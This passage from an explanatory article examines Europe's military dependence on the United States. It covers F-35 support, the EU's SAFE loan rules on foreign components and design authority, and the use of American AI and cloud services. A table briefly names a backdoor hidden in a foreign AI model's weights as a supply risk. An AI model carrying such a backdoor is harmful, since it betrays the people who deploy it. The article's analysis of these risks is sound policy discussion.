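- **Mission data.** These files describe enemy radars and air defences, and the aircraft uses them to plot the route on which it is hardest to detect. An American air force unit programs them for most foreign users, who pay for the work but may not run independent tests outside the United States.
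- **Spare parts.** Manufacturers seal many of the electronic units, so only designated plants can repair them.

If Washington withdrew all three, a fleet could fly until its spare parts ran out, but it would become more vulnerable before then, as its data on enemy defences went out of date. Parts are scarce even in normal times. The share of F-35s able to perform all their missions fell to 25 per cent in fiscal year 2025, according to *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (Scanlon, 2026).

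Israel is the only F-35 user to have negotiated the right to operate its jets outside the American network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, though it still needs parts from abroad. By contrast, the United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defence missiles, and Turkey never received the aircraft it had already paid for.

In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said that users could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify this. Even if he is right, altered software would not supply spare parts or fresh data on Russian radars. TechSpot reported that Tuinman also called the dependence mutual because the Americans need British Rolls-Royce engines. That overstates Europe's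 leverage, since the American firm Pratt & Whitney makes the F-35's main engine.

In RUSI's *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps*, air power specialist Justin Bronk accepts that the dependence is real but gives it a low priority. He argues that if Washington cut off F-35 support during a war, it would be actively preventing an ally from defending itself, and most European members of NATO would then have worse problems because they also rely on American forces to destroy enemy air defences, run command networks and resupply munitions. This argument is persuasive for a Russian attack in which Washington stays out, but weaker for a dispute between allies, such as the one over Greenland, where threatening to withhold parts could influence a government without any fighting.

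Suppliers can also exert control in milder ways than a cut-off. In October 2026 Ukrainian forces reported that their Starshield satellite terminals had stopped working properly above roughly 160 kilometres an hour, which disrupted fast drones. According to *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026), a personal blog, Elon Musk said that the US military and ultimately the president decide such limits, but reports differed on who had imposed this one. Switzerland believed it had a fixed price for its F-35s, but Washington disagreed, and DDPS conceded in *Federal Council determines next steps regarding procurement of fighter aircraft* (2025) that Switzerland could not enforce it. Switzerland now expects to get 30 aircraft instead of 36, according to AFP's *Swiss eyeing fewer F-35 fighter jets due to US price hike* (2026).

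### The 35 per cent limit

The European Union can attach conditions to the money it lends for weapons, although it cannot tell its members which fighters to buy. SAFE (Security Action for Europe) lends member states up to €150 billion for weapons, with up to 45 years to repay. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* (2025) sets the conditions. Generally, at least two countries must buy together, and the main contractors must have their headquarters in the EU, Ukraine, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Components from anywhere else may account for at most 35 per cent of the estimated cost of the finished product's components.

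Suppose the components of a drone system cost €10 million, and €4 million of that goes on American parts:

foreign share = 4 ÷ 10 = 40 per cent

The system fails. If the contractor replaces €500,000 worth of American parts with European ones at the same price, the foreign share falls to 3.5 ÷ 10 = 35 per cent, and the system just passes.

The limit applies to the cost of components, not to the price of the weapon. If the weapon's price were €10 million, including €2 million for assembly and profit, the components would cost €8 million, the foreign share would be 50 per cent, and the contractor would have to replace €1.2 million worth of foreign parts. Expensive substitutes make the test easier to pass because they raise the total cost of components. If the European parts in the first example cost twice as much as the American ones, replacing about €370,000 worth of American parts would be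 enough.

Federico Santopinto of the French institute IRIS raises the more basic problem of how to calculate the percentage in *The Involvement of Third-Country Entities in EU Defence Industrial Policies* (Santopinto, 2025). An earlier EU scheme used the same percentage without specifying a method, and some parts cross borders several times during production. The SAFE regulation leaves the method to guidance that the European Commission may issue. It also makes the buying governments responsible for checking compliance, even though they want the weapon.

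A second rule bars any component, however small its share, from a country that "contravenes the security and defence interests" of the EU and its members. The regulation does not name any such country. If a government decided that China was one, a single Chinese chip, if detected, could disqualify a drone.

### What a cost test misses

As in Ford's supply chain, a component's share of the cost is a poor guide to how much the manufacturer depends on it. Suppose the €10 million system consists of 100 drones, each with one American AI processor that costs €1,000. The processors make up 1 per cent of the component cost, but the contractor cannot build a drone that recognises its target without them.

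| Drone system with €10 million of components | Foreign share | 35% test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4 million of American parts | 40% | Fails | Many parts to replace in a cut-off |
| €3.5 million of American parts | 35% | Passes | Nearly as many parts to replace |
| One €1,000 American processor per drone | 1% | Passes | No new drones if deliveries stop |
| European hardware and a free foreign AI model | 0% | Passes | A backdoor in the weights |

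The checks on suppliers do not close this gap. SAFE's ownership and location rules cover a subcontractor only if it receives at least 15 per cent of the contract's value, provides a critical input and needs classified information. The processor's maker would receive far less than that. A subcontractor outside the permitted countries may receive between 15 and 35 per cent of the contract's value if it worked with the contractor on the product before the regulation took effect. If it did not, the contractor need only promise to study within two years whether it could replace the subcontractor's input.

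American export law creates a further dependence that the percentage does not measure. Santopinto explains that certain American components bring a whole weapon under the US rules known as ITAR. A European government then needs US permission to pass the weapon on to another country, even if the component came from an American-owned factory in Europe. A Baltic state under attack might have to wait for American approval before receiving such weapons from a neighbour.

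### Design authority

For complex weapons, SAFE also requires that the contractor be able to decide how to define, adapt and develop the design without restrictions from a third country or its companies. This includes the legal right to replace or remove restricted components. Specialists call this power "design authority", and a prime contractor does not automatically have it. For example, a European company that builds an American missile under licence manages the work, but the American licensor may control every change to the design.

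The rule covers air and missile defence, naval systems, larger drones, satellites, transport aircraft, electronic warfare and AI. It does not cover ammunition, missiles, artillery, ground combat equipment or small drones (NATO class 1, up to 150 kilograms). Santopinto criticises the exclusion of missiles, which are complex systems, and attributes it to a compromise. When the EU debated an earlier scheme, Germany and the Netherlands wanted to buy American missiles made in Europe under licence, such as the Stinger, while France wanted the scheme to fund only European designs.

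Because the rule concerns restrictions and not nationality, it has some unexpected results for AI. If a contractor builds a surveillance system around an American model that it can reach only through the developer's servers, it cannot alter the model, so the system should fail the test unless the contract lets the contractor switch to another model. An American open-weight model with a permissive licence might pass, since the contractor could retrain or remove it without anyone's permission. Passing would not show that the model is safe, because the test concerns only the freedom to change it.

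A legal right to replace a component is also of little use if nobody else makes a substitute. The contractor in the drone example might be free to remove the American processor but have no European processor to replace it with. Design authority is therefore a good remedy for supplier control but does little when supply is cut off. A stronger rule would require the contractor to have tested at least one substitute for every component that could stop production, regardless of the component's price.

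### Where the loans have gone

The first round of loans left €21.3 billion of the €150 billion unallocated, partly because some countries asked for less than planned. Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan* (2026) reported that Hungary's application was the last in that round. By late October 2026 the EU had paid almost €13.5 billion to 11 countries, according to h.ua's *Єврокомісія оголосила другий раунд SAFE на 21,3 мільярда євро* (2026). The European Commission's *France receives first €2.3 billion payment under SAFE defence instrument* (2026) announced that France received its first €2.3 billion, 15 per cent of its loan, on 4 December. That brings the total paid to at least €15.8 billion.

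These payments are advances of up to 15 per cent of a country's loan, which it can receive before it shows any progress, so the sums are a poor measure of whether Europe depends less on foreign parts. The money is mainly for ammunition, missiles, air defence and ground combat systems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU defence funding begins as Bulgaria and Latvia receive €1b boost* (2026). Of these four, only air defence has to meet the design authority rule.

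The Brussels Times' *Nine nations seek record defence funding in EU’s Security Action plan* (2026) reported on 2 December that nine countries had applied for the remaining money. They asked for a little over €12.1 billion, about a quarter of it for cooperation with Ukraine. About €9 billion will still be unclaimed if the Commission grants every request. Countries that can borrow cheaply on their own have less reason to accept the EU's conditions, so those conditions influence only part of Europe's weapons spending.

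### Partners and Britain

Other countries can negotiate access if they are candidates for EU membership or have a security and defence partnership with the EU. An agreement can open contracts to their companies and loosen the rules for their components, usually in return for a payment. Canada concluded its negotiations in December 2025. The United States has no such partnership, so American firms can take part only through the exceptions, for instance as suppliers within the 35 per cent limit or through European subsidiaries that have passed investment screening.

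Britain signed a partnership in May 2025, but its talks on SAFE collapsed that November, mainly over how much it should pay. It was still an ordinary third-country supplier just before a summit planned for 20 November 2026, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Britain Has a Seat at Europe's Table* (2026). British parts therefore count towards the same limit as American ones. If the €4 million of foreign parts in the drone system were half British and half American, the system would exceed the limit, but an agreement that treated the British half as European would cut the foreign share to 20 per cent.

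Britain's defence minister, Wes Streeting, has said that Britain might join a second version of SAFE if the terms were right, but that NATO must remain the most important defence organisation. According to B.T.'s *EU og Storbritannien arbejder på styrket forsvarssamarbejde før topmøde* (2026), he also warned that industry could not absorb the money if every European country doubled its defence budget tomorrow. This limited capacity is a good reason for the EU to want British factories inside the scheme.

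Britain also depends on the United States. The defence analyst Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, says Washington refused in 2009 to let Britain have a separate laboratory for reprogramming the F-35. Bronk estimated that building a credible British force without the aircraft would take a decade and vast investment. Britain's defence industry relies on American sales too. BAE Systems earned 42 per cent of its revenue in the United States in 2023, compared with 26 per cent in Britain, and a British government that favoured European suppliers too openly could put some of that American business at risk.

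### American AI and cloud services

The EU has no general rule that keeps American AI models or cloud services out of defence. Its AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so national governments choose their own suppliers, subject to conditions such as SAFE's. Many already use American products. In 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven, a targeting and command system from the American company Palantir. European defence ministries are now looking for alternatives to Palantir, according to *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026).

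Ruitenberg (2026) reports in *Europe’s push to reduce US reliance is reshaping the defense space market* that American limits on access to satellite data during recent crises have strengthened the case for European systems. Software that combines such data is hard to replace because, over several years, an army connects its databases to it, trains its staff on it and builds its procedures around it. A second supplier would have to reproduce all those connections before the army could switch.

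France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with the French AI developer Mistral in January 2026, while the German armed forces' IT company chose a Google cloud in 2025. That cloud runs in the IT company's own data centres without a connection to Google's network. Google has no access to the data and could exert pressure mainly by withholding updates, as Anthropic could with the Pentagon's copies of Claude.

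The French route offers more independence in the long run if Mistral's models are good enough for the task and do not depend on American processors. Training and running large models requires thousands of chips, most of them designed by Nvidia. A European model therefore frees Europe from an American company's terms of use but leaves it exposed to American export controls on hardware. The Anthropic rulings give European governments another reason for caution, because an American vendor may now be more reluctant to insist on limits that its own government opposes.

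### Grants and economic security

SAFE is temporary, and its last payments are due by the end of 2030. The European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP) is meant to make the approach more lasting. It offers €1.5 billion in grants for 2025 to 2027 and applies the same 35 per cent limit. Grants can help a company build a production line before it has orders, which SAFE's loans to buyers do less directly. But the sum is only 1 per cent of SAFE's, too little to replace many foreign suppliers. The *EDIP Regulation* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2025) also sets up measures to make sure defence products are available in time, as its full title indicates.

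The EU applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. In December 2025 the Commission set out an economic security doctrine that treats heavy reliance on one foreign supplier as a danger in itself and includes the defence and space industries among its priorities. It calls for more active use of existing tools, such as investment screening, trade measures and public procurement. SAFE already relies on investment screening to admit foreign-owned companies, although the Nexperia affair began years after the company's Chinese owner bought it.

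### How much should Europe pay for preference?

The case for European preference rests partly on control over how weapons are used and partly on how quickly they arrive. Ukraine received large quantities of Western weapons, but the donors restricted how it could use them. Santopinto also doubts that buying American is always faster. American factories are under strain, and in a crisis they would supply the US armed forces first. In 2025 Santopinto cited a crisis involving Israel and Iran as an example, and the United States went to war with Iran the following year. In the long term, European companies will not develop alternatives if their governments keep buying American products.

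Against this, European products may cost more, arrive later or not exist at all. Suppose a country has €1 billion to spend and can buy an American interceptor missile for €4 million or a European one for €5 million:

American missiles = 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250

European missiles = 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200

By buying European, the country gets 50 fewer missiles but more control over them. If the European missiles also arrive two years later, the country is less well defended in the meantime. But if Washington diverted half of the American order to its own forces, the country would receive only 125 missiles and would have been better off buying European. SAFE purchases are free of VAT, which lowers the defence ministry's bill but not the total cost to the state, because the treasury loses the tax.

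European countries judge this trade-off differently. Santopinto reports that Central European and Baltic states, which feel most threatened by Russia, want whatever weapons they can get soonest and hope that buying American will keep the United States committed to their defence. Italy and Sweden fear that strict rules would mainly benefit French and German companies. Poland prefers South Korean weapons that come with the technology to make them at home, and may favour stricter European rules once its own industry can design such weapons.

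European limits on foreign weapons and parts also cause friction with Washington. American officials objected to the EU's rules for defence research funding as early as 2019. Bronk warns that cancelling American contracts would provoke the Trump administration, and considers it almost impossible to replace all American-made or American-supported weapons within a decade. SAFE avoids the worst of this friction because it bans nothing. A country can still buy F-35s with its own money, and a third of the components in a SAFE weapon can be American.

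Preference for European products is therefore worth paying for where they exist or could exist within a few years, as with drones, software and many kinds of ammunition. For the F-35, larger stocks of spare parts and more local repair work would reduce dependence sooner than a new fighter could. For cases in between, Santopinto sensibly suggests that the EU fund a weapon of foreign design only if European industry has no alternative, and that it be required to start financing one at the same time. Like a waiver for Chinese magnets that requires an order from a new plant, this rule would let armed forces buy what they need now while giving a future supplier a reason to invest.
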